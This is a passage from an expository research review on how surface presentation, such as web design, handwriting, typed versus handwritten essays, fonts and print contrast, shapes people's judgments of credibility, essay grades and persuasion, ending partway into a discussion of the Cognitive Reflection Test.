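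The circumstances may also explain part of the difference in comments. The experts had good reason to sound rigorous, since they gave their names, knew the study was for Consumers Union, a well-known consumer organisation, and received $100 each plus the same amount for a charity. The ordinary users were doing a small favour for a charity and had little incentive to study the sites closely.

### The same content with a different design

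Experiments can test the effect of design more directly by changing the design and keeping the text the same. Robins and Holmes saved 21 web pages about making websites accessible to disabled people and made a second version of each without its visual design. They showed all 42 versions in mixed order to 20 students, most of them studying library science. The students imagined that they were looking for sources for a class paper and rated their first impression of each page's credibility with a dial that ran from −7 (not credible at all) to 7 (fully credible).

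In Robins and Holmes's study, the original pages had an average credibility score of 1.05, and the versions stripped of their design averaged −0.55. The original scored higher in 19 of the 21 pairs, but the difference was statistically significant in only seven. In one of those seven, the stripped page scored 2.1 points higher, and Robins and Holmes suggest that removing the design had made it simpler and clearer. A more elaborate design can therefore make a page less credible, perhaps by making it harder to take in.

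This experiment is better evidence that design affects credibility than the comments are, but it doesn't show how much design matters to someone who reads the page. Students were told to go by first impressions and took 3.42 seconds on average to respond. Three students who read the text averaged 9.79 seconds, but they were too few to establish whether reading reduces the effect of design. Some students may also have worked out what the experiment was about, because everyone saw both versions of every page.

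The stripped pages did not always keep all the content of the originals. One lost a logo and a state government seal, which identify who is responsible for the page. Its two versions got almost the same score, possibly because the headings still showed that it belonged to a government department. If other pages lost similar marks and had no headings to replace them, part of the fall in credibility was a reasonable response to missing information about the source. The rest could come from differences in ease of processing, a halo effect or how careful the author seemed, and the experiment can't separate these.

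### Impressions in 50 milliseconds

Another much-cited finding is that people judge a website in 50 milliseconds. It comes from three studies that Gitte Lindgaard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada published in 2006. According to MediaPost, a trade publication, the researchers flashed home pages at participants for varying lengths of time and asked them to rate each page from 1 (very unappealing) to 100 (very appealing). Pages that appealed to people who saw them for half a second also tended to appeal to people who saw them for only 50 milliseconds.

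Participants rated visual appeal, not credibility, but BBC News' *First impressions count for web* (2006) reported that internet users make up their minds about a site's "quality" in that time. MediaPost wrote that people can judge appeal "accurately", but the studies showed only that the ratings were consistent. Lindgaard's team had also picked pages that ranged from ugly to attractive, and ratings of such different pages will agree more closely than ratings of pages that all look fairly professional. A person choosing between two banks or two hospitals is usually comparing fairly professional pages.

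In a follow-up study by Lindgaard and colleagues, participants saw home pages for 50 milliseconds and judged their appeal, trustworthiness or usability, according to the usability firm Human Factors International. Nobody can read a paragraph in that time, so participants had little except a page's appearance by which to judge its trustworthiness. A close match between ratings of appeal and trust would therefore be unsurprising, and it would not show that the first impression lasts once people start to read.

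### Leaving the page to check its source

All these studies asked people to judge a site by looking at it. *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019) compared this approach with that of professional fact-checkers. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. One task used two pages about bullying, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, and the other from the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away over the Academy's support for adoption by same-sex couples.

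The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and read it closely, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new browser tabs to look up the organisation behind it. They reached sounder conclusions in much less time, using a method that Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The historians had difficulty even though evaluating sources is a large part of their work. But fact-checkers also have more practice with websites, so the comparison does not prove that lateral reading alone explains their better results.

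Teaching other people the method is a better test. In Wineburg and colleagues' *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), 271 high-school students had six 50-minute lessons on the method as part of a government course. They improved more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes did. The researchers matched the two groups but did not assign students at random, so differences between the classes may explain some of the gain.

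Brief advice seems to help less reliably. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (2022), Panizza and colleagues ran two online experiments with 5,387 people and showed some of them a pop-up recommending fact-checkers' techniques. The pop-up made people more likely to use the techniques, but it improved their accuracy only when they didn't already know the source.

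Aslett and colleagues found in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024) that people who searched online to check a false news story became more likely to believe it, particularly when the search returned low-quality sites. Searching for the claim can turn up other pages that repeat it. Searching for the organisation that made the claim, as the fact-checkers did, may be less likely to cause this problem.

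## Handwriting, typing and layout in the grading of essays

The effect of presentation is easier to isolate in essays than in web pages, where removing the design can also remove information about the source. A researcher can have one essay copied neatly, copied in a scrawl, or typed with every mistake left in, and then give the copies to different teachers. The words stay the same, so a difference in average marks must come from presentation or from chance. Because the teachers read whole texts, often with marking criteria, these studies are a closer model for comparing AI answers with different formatting than experiments on single trivia statements are.

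In 1927, James had teachers mark four average school compositions, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later, the teachers marked them again, after he had swapped the quality of the handwriting on two of them. Compositions scored nine points higher when they were in good handwriting.

### Legibility, spelling and grammar

Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, combined the results of 17 papers on how presentation affects marks. The effects are in standard deviations, and a negative number means lower marks:

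| Change to the essay | Effect on marks | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less legible handwriting | −0.76 | −1.05 to −0.50 | 9 |
| Less legible, school students' essays | −1.03 | −1.29 to −0.76 | 5 |
| Less legible, college students' essays | −0.39 | −0.75 to −0.04 | 4 |
| Spelling errors | −0.38 | −0.56 to −0.20 | 5 |
| Grammar errors | −0.56 | −0.77 to −0.36 | 5 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | −0.48 | −0.64 to −0.32 | 7 |

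Spelling is part of the text, so it is a surface cue only when raters are supposed to be judging something else. In seven of the ten experiments on spelling and grammar, researchers asked raters to judge the quality of the content. Raters still generally gave lower marks to the versions with errors, although some of the grammar errors may have made the content harder to follow.

The number of errors did not predict the size of the effect. One experiment with 3% of the words misspelled found a drop of 0.59, while another with 13% misspelled found no drop. Five experiments are too few to show how marks change as errors accumulate, and none tested an essay with only 1% or 2% of the words misspelled.

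The difference between school and college essays may be due more to who marked them than to the students' age. Experienced teachers marked the essays in four of the five school experiments, while trainee teachers marked them in three of the four college experiments. In the one school experiment with trainees, the effect was −0.38, almost the same as the college average. Two of the largest school effects also come from a single 1929 paper, in which two groups of 225 teachers marked the same composition.

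### Whether ease of reading explains the legibility effect

In 2010 Greifeneder and colleagues tested whether neat handwriting earns better marks because teachers mistake processing fluency, here the ease of reading an essay, for quality. Participants rated essays more favourably when the handwriting was more legible. But Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013) report in *About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets* that legibility no longer affected judgments of quality when the researchers told participants that it affects how easy an essay feels to read. Reber and Greifeneder say more cautiously that grading became less biased.

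Discounting should produce this result. However, raters can also tell from the explanation that the experimenter suspects them of marking the handwriting. A rater who had marked a scrawled essay down because it looked careless could then stop doing so, even if ease of reading had never influenced the mark. In a stronger test, the experimenter would blame the difficulty on something else, such as poor lighting. This would give raters a reason to distrust the feeling of difficulty without drawing their attention to the handwriting.

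Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues (2012) found the legibility effect again in *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments*, which reports a pre-test and two experiments with 132 German students in total. Participants evaluated several essays of varying quality, some in legible handwriting and some in less legible handwriting, and the researchers swapped which essays were legible for other participants. This improves on older studies that used a single composition, where the result might have depended on something peculiar to that text.

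Greifeneder and colleagues also considered whether raters guess the writer's gender from the handwriting and let that guess affect the mark. They found that such guesses did not explain the effect and concluded that ease of reading did. Ruling out gender makes that conclusion more plausible but does not establish it, because raters might also take messy writing as a sign of carelessness.

According to Graham and colleagues, Huck and Bounds reported in 1972 that legibility influenced raters whose own handwriting was neat but not those whose handwriting was messy. Perhaps people who write messily find messy writing easier to read, as the fluency account would require. They may also just be less inclined to penalize it.

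### Why typed essays lost marks

Researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which runs many American exams, found that typed essays got lower marks than handwritten ones, even though typed text is usually easier to read. They were preparing to offer a test for prospective teachers on computer and had expected typed essays to do better. They reported the finding in a 1992 paper and again in a 1994 journal article by Powers and colleagues.

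*Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992) found that handwritten versions of essays scored higher on average than typed versions, whichever way the essay had originally been written. According to Education Week (1994), the researchers selected 32 people who had each written one essay by hand and another on a computer. They had the handwritten essays typed without corrections and the typed ones copied out by hand, and raters then scored the handwritten and typed versions mixed together.

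Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, found the same penalty in essays by American schoolchildren in grades 4, 8 and 10. Two raters scored each essay using the marking criteria from the Massachusetts state test. Each gave up to six points for developing the topic and up to four for English conventions such as spelling and grammar, and their combined score could range from 4 to 20. Typed essays lost 2.0 points in grade 4, 2.2 in grade 8 and 1.4 in grade 10.

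All the raters agreed that the typed versions were easier to read, so ease of reading did not guarantee a better mark. It could still have raised the typed essays' marks slightly, while something else lowered them more.

One possible explanation for the penalty on typed essays is that they look shorter than handwritten ones and so may seem to have taken less effort. Russell and Tao tested this by printing the typed essays again in larger, double-spaced type. The change made little difference in grades 4 and 8, and in grade 10 the longer-looking versions scored 0.9 points lower, though this could have been chance. Apparent length therefore explains little, if any, of the penalty.

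Another possible reason is that errors stand out more in type. Russell and Tao had two readers mark the errors in 30 essays, with each reader seeing a given essay in only one form. The readers marked an average of 8.2 spelling errors per typed essay and 4.7 per handwritten one. They also marked about four times as many confusing passages in the typed versions. The wording was identical in both, so clear type seems to have helped readers notice problems.

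If raters are supposed to assess spelling but overlook nearly half the mistakes in handwritten essays, the lower mark for a typed essay may be the more accurate one. Part of the typed-essay penalty could then be leniency towards handwriting.

Russell and Tao (2004), in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, went on to test the role of errors with 60 other grade 8 essays and eight raters. They compared the handwritten originals with exact copies in Times New Roman, copies with the spelling corrected, and copies in Lucida Handwriting, a font that resembles cursive script:

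| Version | Topic development (2 to 12) | English conventions (2 to 8) | Total (4 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 8.85 | 6.45 | 15.30 |
| Typed | 8.03 | 5.98 | 14.02 |
| Typed, spelling corrected | 8.37 | 6.47 | 14.83 |
| Typed in a script font | 9.10 | 6.65 | 15.75 |

Correcting the spelling recovered about 0.8 of the 1.3 points that essays lost when typed. It closed the whole gap in English conventions but less than half of the gap in topic development, where spelling should not count. Russell and Tao conclude that visible spelling errors explain at most a fraction of the penalty, since the improvement was not statistically significant. But 60 essays were too few to distinguish a small contribution from a large one.

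The comparison is also slightly unfair to handwriting, because the corrected copies contained no spelling errors while the handwritten originals kept all of theirs. To test whether type makes errors more visible, researchers could correct the spelling in both versions and check whether the gap between them shrank.

The result for the script font is the hardest to reconcile with a simple fluency account. Half of the eight raters complained that it was very difficult to read, and one reported being able only to scan for predictable features. Yet the copies in this font received the highest marks, 1.7 points above the same text in Times New Roman. In Oppenheimer's experiment, a hard-to-read italic typeface had made an author seem slightly less intelligent. His readers were forming an impression of a writer, whereas raters marking school essays are partly looking for mistakes, and they will miss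 some if the font makes them skim.

Raters may also expect more of typed work. In interviews after the first study, five of Russell and Tao's raters said they had to keep reminding themselves that the typed essays were not final drafts. Nearly all the teachers said their own students wrote drafts by hand and typed the finished version. This is plausible, but no rater mentioned applying different standards until Russell and Tao told them about the penalty and asked for possible reasons. They may have been working out an explanation rather than remembering what they did.

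Four raters said that handwriting made them feel closer to the student, and one took crossings-out as a sign of real effort. Such signs can't be essential to handwriting's advantage, because essays in the script font had no crossings-out and still scored as well as handwritten ones. Farnum and colleagues had also found higher marks for essays that someone other than the student had copied out by hand.

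### What an effect is worth in marks

Multiplying a standardised effect by the standard deviation of the marks converts it into marks. In Russell and Tao's second study, the standard deviation of the total score was about 2.7 points. The average penalty that Graham and colleagues found for typing, 0.48, would therefore be 1.3 points on the scale from 4 to 20. The confidence interval, 0.32 to 0.64, corresponds to 0.9 to 1.7 points. On an exam marked out of 100 with a standard deviation of 12, the same effect would lower the mark by about 6 points.

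A penalty of this size matters most for essays near the pass mark. If examiners set the pass mark at the average for typed essays and the marks follow a bell curve, half of the typed essays would pass, compared with about 68% of the same essays if they were handwritten.

Graham and colleagues convert their legibility result for school essays into a fall from the 50th percentile to somewhere between the 22nd and the 10th. In many of the legibility experiments, a large group of raters marked the same composition, so the standard deviation reflects how much raters disagree about one essay, not how much students differ. Calculating the change in a student's class rank would require the standard deviation across students.

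Suppose that different raters' marks for one essay have a standard deviation of 6 points out of 100, while different students' marks have one of 12. Poor handwriting, with an effect of 1.03, then lowers a mark by about 6 points, which would drop an average student to about the 30th percentile of the class. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than the published conversion implies. For the same reason, the table's figures for legibility and typing can't be compared directly.

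### Rubrics, training and fonts

In Russell and Tao's second study, typing lowered essays' scores for topic development by 0.48 standard deviations and for English conventions by 0.38. Scoring ideas and correctness separately therefore did not keep spelling and typeface out of the judgment of ideas, even though all the raters had received three hours of standard training with the rubric.

The training materials may have contributed to the penalty. The sample essays for each score were all handwritten, so raters learned what a good essay looks like in a form that hides some errors. One rater said she had applied different standards to the two forms and would have liked typed samples as well. Adding typed samples would be an easy improvement, though nobody in these studies tested it separately.

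Russell and Tao gave four other raters extra training about the typed-essay penalty. The raters read about earlier research, compared the same essays in typed and handwritten form, and practised scoring them. Russell and Tao also encouraged them to count errors mentally and to consider what was influencing them before settling on a score. They then gave typed essays an average of 15.22 points and handwritten ones 15.07, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

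The gap closed mainly because these raters scored typed essays 1.2 points higher than the raters without extra training had. This made the marks fairer if the penalty for typing came from unreasonable expectations. But if it came from noticing real errors, the training may have taught raters to overlook them in both typed and handwritten essays. Equal averages are consistent with either explanation, and four raters are too few to show that the training would work in a large exam.

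Farnum and colleagues had less success with a similar approach. They changed their training to address the likely causes of the penalty, double-spaced the typed essays and repeated the experiment with new raters. The gap shrank by about 25%. Graham and colleagues describe this result as similar to Russell and Tao's, but Russell and Tao found no remaining effect. Farnum and colleagues considered the remaining gap too small to affect many decisions about who qualified as a teacher, but still recommended that examiners monitor it during scoring.

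Training may work partly by changing which features raters think it is fair to count. In *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation* (2005), 53 teachers marked compositions that experts had already graded at 80%. The versions differed in legibility, writing tools and decorative layout such as colour or underlining. Teachers let a feature affect the grade when they considered it relevant and fair to count, and ignored features they considered irrelevant.

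In *Was bleibt hängen* ("What sticks"), Tempel and Renner (2020) found that people gave the same essay better grades when the handwriting was appealing than when it was scrawled. Telling some readers of the scrawled version that the writer had a motor impairment made them remember less of what the essay said, possibly because thinking about the disability left them less attention for the argument.

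The script font removed the penalty but made raters read less carefully, so changing the font is a poor remedy. Typing out every handwritten essay would put all the essays in the same form, but Russell and Tao considered this impractical for large exams.

### Digital exams

Exams taken on a computer avoid the problem of transcription, but students may write differently when they type. Russell and Tao therefore distinguish how a student produces an essay (the mode of composition) from how the rater sees it (the mode of presentation). In earlier experiments by Russell and colleagues, students who were used to computers performed better on computer than on paper, by about 0.4 to just over 1.0 standard deviations. In one of them, 67% of such students reached a passing level on computer and 30% on paper.

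Typing's effects on the quality of students' writing and on raters' scoring can cancel out. If typing improves what students write by 0.5 standard deviations and raters deduct 0.48 for the typed appearance, exam results will show almost no difference. Stoukou, Papargyris and Coniam, in *A comparability study of handwritten versus typed responses*, found only a small difference between typed and handwritten English tests taken from 2019 to 2022. But different candidates chose or received each format, so this doesn't show that raters scored the same words the same way in both.

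In *Are we testing what we think we are* (Coss, 2025), 60 university students learning Chinese each wrote one response by hand and typed another. They wrote more and scored higher when they typed. Typing Chinese usually means entering the pronunciation and choosing a character from a list, which is easier than recalling every stroke, so the advantage may be larger than it would be in English. The higher scores may also be a reasonable reward for the additional material.

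Only studies that transcribe the same text can isolate the effect of presentation, and a more recent one found the opposite of the older result. *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments* (2020) reports that raters scored typed transcripts higher than the handwritten originals for both content and style. The size of the difference depended on the text's quality, genre and number of grammatical errors.

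Raters' expectations may have changed as drafting on a computer became normal, so that type no longer suggests a finished essay. The mix of essays could also explain the reversal. Clear type should help a well-written essay that raters would otherwise struggle to read, but may hurt one whose faults were hard to see in handwriting. Neither explanation has direct support from an experiment that varies both the errors and the raters' expectations. The reversal makes the average penalty of 0.48 a doubtful guide to exams today, especially since that average comes entirely from studies published between 1991 and 2004.

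Whether raters read essays on a screen or on paper seems to matter less. In *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, Powers and Farnum (1997) found a slight advantage for handwritten essays but no sign that the reading medium changed scores.

Exam boards have little evidence from real exams. *On screen Assessment and Mode Effects*, a British review, cites 78 empirical studies, but only ten used exams that counted towards a result. Only four used high-stakes exams for students of about the same age as those taking GCSEs and A levels, the main school qualifications in England. *Making sense of mode effects* points out that an average for a whole test can hide strong effects on individual questions, and that many studies describe their exams in too little detail to judge whether the results apply elsewhere.

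## When raters weigh arguments and when they rely on surface cues

The raters in the essay studies had a whole text to read, and many had marking criteria and training, yet handwriting and type still affected their marks. Most people read less carefully than that. Psychologists who study persuasion have tried to predict when people judge a message by how well its reasons support its conclusion (its argument quality) and when they rely on surface cues. Their term, "peripheral cue", also covers facts about the source, such as a speaker's expertise or charm.

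### Two models of persuasion

In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are motivated and able to do this take the central route and judge the message mostly by the quality of its arguments. People who lack either take the peripheral route and rely on surface cues. Ability includes knowledge of the subject, which may be why the health and finance experts in the website study seldom mentioned design.

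Chaiken (1980) introduced the heuristic-systematic model in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion*. Systematic processing means working to understand and evaluate the arguments. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule learned from experience, such as that experts are usually right. Such rules save effort but lead to more mistakes, so Chaiken expects people to think harder when being right matters to them.

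The peripheral route is broader than heuristic processing because it includes the effect of merely associating an opinion with something pleasant, such as food. In Chaiken's account of heuristic processing, readers are still trying to work out whether the conclusion is correct. Explanations of fluency differ in the same way, since the pleasure account describes an association and the ecological account describes a learned rule. On either account, ease should matter most to readers who are not thinking hard.

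Chaiken tested her model on 183 students, who read an interview with a university administrator. He either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for an unpopular proposal, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Students who expected to discuss the proposal at a later session changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, by about 1.7 points on a 15-point scale, but the administrator's likability made no reliable difference (0.6 points). Among students who expected to discuss something else, likability made a difference of 1.4 points, while the number of arguments made no reliable difference (0.8 points).

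Despite the apparent reversal, the difference between the two groups was not significant for either likability (p = 0.25) or the number of arguments (p = 0.24). A second experiment with 80 students did find a significant difference between groups, but it compared one argument from a likable speaker with five from an unlikable one, so it could not separate the effect of the speaker from that of the arguments.

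### The senior-exam experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, pointed out another problem with Chaiken's design. The number of arguments may be a cue, because people can notice that a speaker has many arguments without thinking about any of them. Their own experiment always used eight arguments and varied their quality.

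They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the university was considering changes in policy. Each student then heard a recording that proposed making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they could graduate. The researchers varied three things:

- **Personal relevance.** The changes would take effect either the following year or in ten years, when none of the students would be affected.
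- **Source expertise.** The recording was supposedly based on a report by either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education or a class at a local high school.
- **Argument quality.** The strong arguments used statistics and other data, for example that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak ones relied on opinions and anecdotes, for example that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

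The table gives the students' average attitudes to the exam in standard deviations, where higher numbers are more favourable. Another 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18.

| Exam would start | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

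When the exam might affect the students, strong arguments raised their attitudes by about 1.1 on average and an expert source by only 0.1. When the exam would not affect them, strong arguments raised attitudes by about 0.3 and an expert source by 0.7. Students with no personal stake responded more favourably to weak arguments from the Carnegie Commission than to strong ones from a high-school class, although this difference was not significant.

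The evidence is weaker than the pattern of results suggests. Each condition had only about 18 students, and the change in the effect of expertise was barely significant at the 5% level. The change in the effect of argument quality was somewhat more secure (p < 0.02).

Students also judged the source partly by the arguments. They rated the author as more qualified after strong arguments than after weak ones (7.6 against 4.9 on an 11-point scale), a larger difference than between the expert and non-expert sources (6.8 against 5.7).

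Students with no personal stake remembered as many of the arguments as students who had one, so they had apparently been listening, but the quality of the arguments affected their opinions less. A comprehension or memory test can therefore show that raters have taken in a text, but not that they have weighed its reasons.

Petty and colleagues classed arguments as strong if they mostly prompted favourable thoughts in a pretest, and as weak if they mostly prompted objections. The experiment shows when people respond to arguments that seem good on reflection, but such arguments can still be wrong.

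In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements, where sports celebrities had more influence on students who were less involved with the product. Expertise and fame are facts about people rather than features of presentation. *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* is closer to the question of layout because its two experiments varied which of two people in a conversation was more visually prominent. Highly involved observers responded to the arguments regardless of which speaker stood out, while less involved observers gave "top of the head" judgments.

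### Three things a list can do

A feature of presentation can serve as a surface cue, but it can also help readers follow an argument or bias how they interpret it. Suppose a writer breaks up a dense paragraph into a list of six points. A reader who isn't paying much attention may assume that six points make a good case. A reader who wants to follow the argument but is struggling with the paragraph may find the reasons easier to see in the list. A reader who is already thinking about the argument may take the tidy list as a sign of a careful author, and so interpret doubtful points generously.

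The elaboration likelihood model allows for all three effects, and they lead to different predictions:

| What the list does | Effect on a strong argument | Effect on a weak argument | Readers most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves as a cue | Raises its rating | Raises its rating | Those making little effort |
| Helps people follow the argument | Raises its rating | Lowers its rating | Those willing to think but short of ability |
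| Biases how people read it | Raises its rating if the reasons are open to interpretation | Raises its rating if the reasons are open to interpretation | Those thinking about the reasons |

An experiment that reformats only good texts cannot separate these three effects, because all of them predict higher ratings. Adding pairs of bad texts with the same content but different formatting would help, since a list that makes reasoning easier to follow should also make its faults easier to see. Clear type may have had this effect in Russell and Tao's study, where readers noticed more errors in typed essays than in handwritten versions.

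The same feature can also help one reader and hinder another. Petty and colleagues describe an experiment in which rhetorical questions made people think more about a message when it had little personal relevance, but disrupted their thinking when it was highly relevant. A heading could plausibly do the same, drawing in someone skimming but interrupting someone following the argument closely.

### One process or two

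Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson rejected the division into two routes. On their single-process account, an expert's endorsement and an argument are both evidence, and people use both in the same way, by applying a rule that links the evidence to a conclusion. The evidence's influence depends on how relevant it seems and how much effort it takes to use.

In the senior-exam experiment, students with nothing at stake may have relied on the source of the report simply because that information was easier to use. They learned who was behind the report from a brief description, but had to listen to eight developed arguments. If so, reversing the difficulty should reverse the result. People making little effort should follow the argument when there is only one, it is short and obvious, and the account of the author's credentials is long and complicated.

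The elaboration likelihood model also allows expertise to serve as an argument for someone who is thinking carefully, so its defenders can answer the objection. But this flexibility makes the model harder to test. If a feature can be a cue, an argument, an aid or a bias, almost any result will fit the model unless researchers predict the feature's role in advance.

In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff instead favoured a model by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people have more attention available when a task demands more. On this view, people could use arguments and cues together.

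Both accounts imply that hurried readers will rely on whatever takes the least effort, such as a page's layout, which they can take in at a glance. The dispute matters more for deciding whether those readers are making a mistake. A student with no stake in an exam policy has good reason to trust a national commission over a high-school class, but dark print gives no comparable reason to believe a statement.

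### The replications

Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis supports the prediction that argument quality matters more when people are motivated and able to think about the arguments. But publication bias may have inflated the pooled effect, so large replications give a better estimate of its size.

The best-known replication concerns need for cognition, a person's tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported in 1983 that argument quality had more influence on people with a high need for cognition. In Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten psychology experiments, Ebersole et al. (2016) tested 2,365 people in university laboratories and found no sign of this effect (p = 0.72). The interaction between need for cognition and argument quality accounted for about 17% of the relevant variation in people's judgments in the original study and practically none in the replication.

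People still found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but the difference was much smaller than in 1983. Converted to Cohen's d, it fell from roughly 2.4 to 0.4. This may explain part of the failure, because if people hardly distinguish between strong and weak arguments, there is little effect for need for cognition to moderate.

Many Labs 3 had also measured need for cognition with six questions instead of the original 34 to save time. The short scale was fairly unreliable, with a reliability of 0.67 out of 1. But random error of that size should reduce the variation explained by only about a third, so it can't by itself explain why the effect disappeared.

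Petty and Cacioppo listed several possible limitations of the replication, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of them. They found the original pattern with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs 3 procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated this comparison with 1,219 people at nine sites. The revised procedure again produced the predicted pattern (p < 0.001), but the effect was about an eighth of its 1983 size. They also could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs 3 procedure (p = 0.135).

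The critics of Many Labs 3 were therefore right that the effect exists, but it seems to be small. These studies tested a personality trait, so they are not replications of the senior-exam experiment, which tested personal relevance. An experimenter can vary relevance much more sharply than a trait. Even so, an experiment with 18 people in each condition can easily overstate an effect, so the figures of 1.1 and 0.7 are probably too high.

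### Fluency when attention is short

If people use ease of processing as a shortcut, they should rely on it more when they are distracted or don't much care about the answer. Earlier researchers had distracted people while they first read the statements, which also affects what they remember later. In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement In and Out of a Deep Processing Context*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) instead varied the conditions while people were judging the statements.

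In the first experiment, 113 students listened to a list of statements and later judged the truth of 20, half of which were repeated. Before they started, they memorised a string of eight characters. Half the students wrote it down immediately, while the others had to remember it until they finished. The researchers also asked some students for their first impressions and told others to be careful and accurate.

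| Instruction | Memory load | Repeated statements judged true | New statements judged true | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be careful | No | 70.8% | 46.1% | 24.7 |
| Be careful | Yes | 80.5% | 40.9% | 39.6 |
| First impression | No | 85.0% | 45.7% | 39.3 |
| First impression | Yes | 75.8% | 42.3% | 33.5 |

Repetition had the smallest effect on students who were trying to be careful and had nothing else to remember, though the effect was still considerable. It was larger when either condition was missing, as both models of persuasion predict, but did not increase further when both were missing. The careful, undistracted students may have relied less on ease and more on other knowledge, but the experiment did not measure whether their answers were more accurate.

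The second experiment varied print contrast and showed 62 students only new statements. Contrast made no difference overall. In three of the four conditions, students judged the high-contrast statements, which were easier to read, slightly truer. Students in the fourth condition, who were careful and undistracted, judged them less true than the low-contrast ones (d = 0.74). Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest that these students noticed the print, suspected it might be influencing them and overcorrected.

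If careful and careless readers respond to print in opposite ways, a study that combines them could find no effect even though print influenced both. This might help explain the uneven results of research on contrast. But each condition had only about 15 students, and the combined effect in the other three conditions was barely significant (p = 0.047), so a larger study should test the reversal.

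Other evidence gives less support to the idea that thoughtful people rely less on fluency. Garcia-Marques and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which need for cognition did not change the illusory truth effect, and Nadarevic and colleagues found that time pressure did not increase the effect. Time pressure may have made little difference because people with plenty of time were not being especially careful either. In the first experiment, a memory load increased the effect of repetition only among students who had been told to be careful. Giving raters more time may therefore do little to reduce their reliance on fluency unless they also have a reason to use that time.

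### Surface effects in proportion

Even without special encouragement, people distinguish fairly well between true and false news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 effects from studies in which 194,438 participants in 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found to be false. On average, participants rated true news as more accurate (d = 1.12, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22), and 298 of the 303 effects were in this direction. Participants were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32), so their mistakes tended towards excessive doubt.

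The difference in ratings between true and false news is much larger than the effect of repeating a headline (0.17) or changing colour contrast (0.13), though the studies differ so much that the comparison is rough. Fact-checkers may also choose unusually blatant falsehoods, which would be easier to judge than ordinary claims.

A d of 1.12 also does not show that people were weighing evidence, since a headline contains very little. Pfänder and Altay note that false news tends to be more sensational and surprising, and that people may pick up on this. Readers can therefore judge headlines correctly partly from their tone. Similarly, ordinary visitors ranked websites much as experts did, though they talked mostly about design.

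The meta-analysis also compared plain headlines with headlines that had pictures. Pictures made no detectable difference to how well people told true from false (−0.01, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.27), but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as those of repetition or contrast. Excessive doubt was 0.22 higher in studies with pictures, so there is no sign that pictures made people gullible. But different studies used different formats, so something else about the studies could explain these results.

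A surface cue matters more when the competing items would otherwise get similar ratings. Suppose that ratings of true and false headlines follow bell curves whose means are 1.12 standard deviations apart. A randomly chosen true headline would then get a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time. If repetition raised the rating of every false headline by 0.17 standard deviations, this would fall to 75%. But if two texts differed in quality by only 0.2 standard deviations, the better one would get the higher rating 56% of the time, and the same boost to the worse one would reduce this to 51%. A cue too weak to make people believe an obvious falsehood could therefore remove almost all of the better text's advantage in a close comparison, such as one between two competent AI answers to the same question.

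## Whether hard-to-read text improves reasoning and learning

If careless readers rely on surface cues, making them read more carefully might help. In 2007 a group of psychologists reported that poor print could do this. They reasoned that people take difficulty as a sign that a task needs care, so hard-to-read text might improve readers' thinking even if it makes the author look worse. Others soon claimed that people also remember hard-to-read material better. The two claims need separate tests, because someone can memorise a list without reasoning about it, or solve a puzzle and then forget it.

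### Trick problems in a hard font

The best-known evidence about reasoning comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. It has three short arithmetic problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so

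x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

and the ball costs 5 cents. The algebra is easy, but people have to doubt their first answer before they will bother with it.

In the widget problem, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets (5 minutes, not 100). In the last problem, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake (day 47, not day 24).

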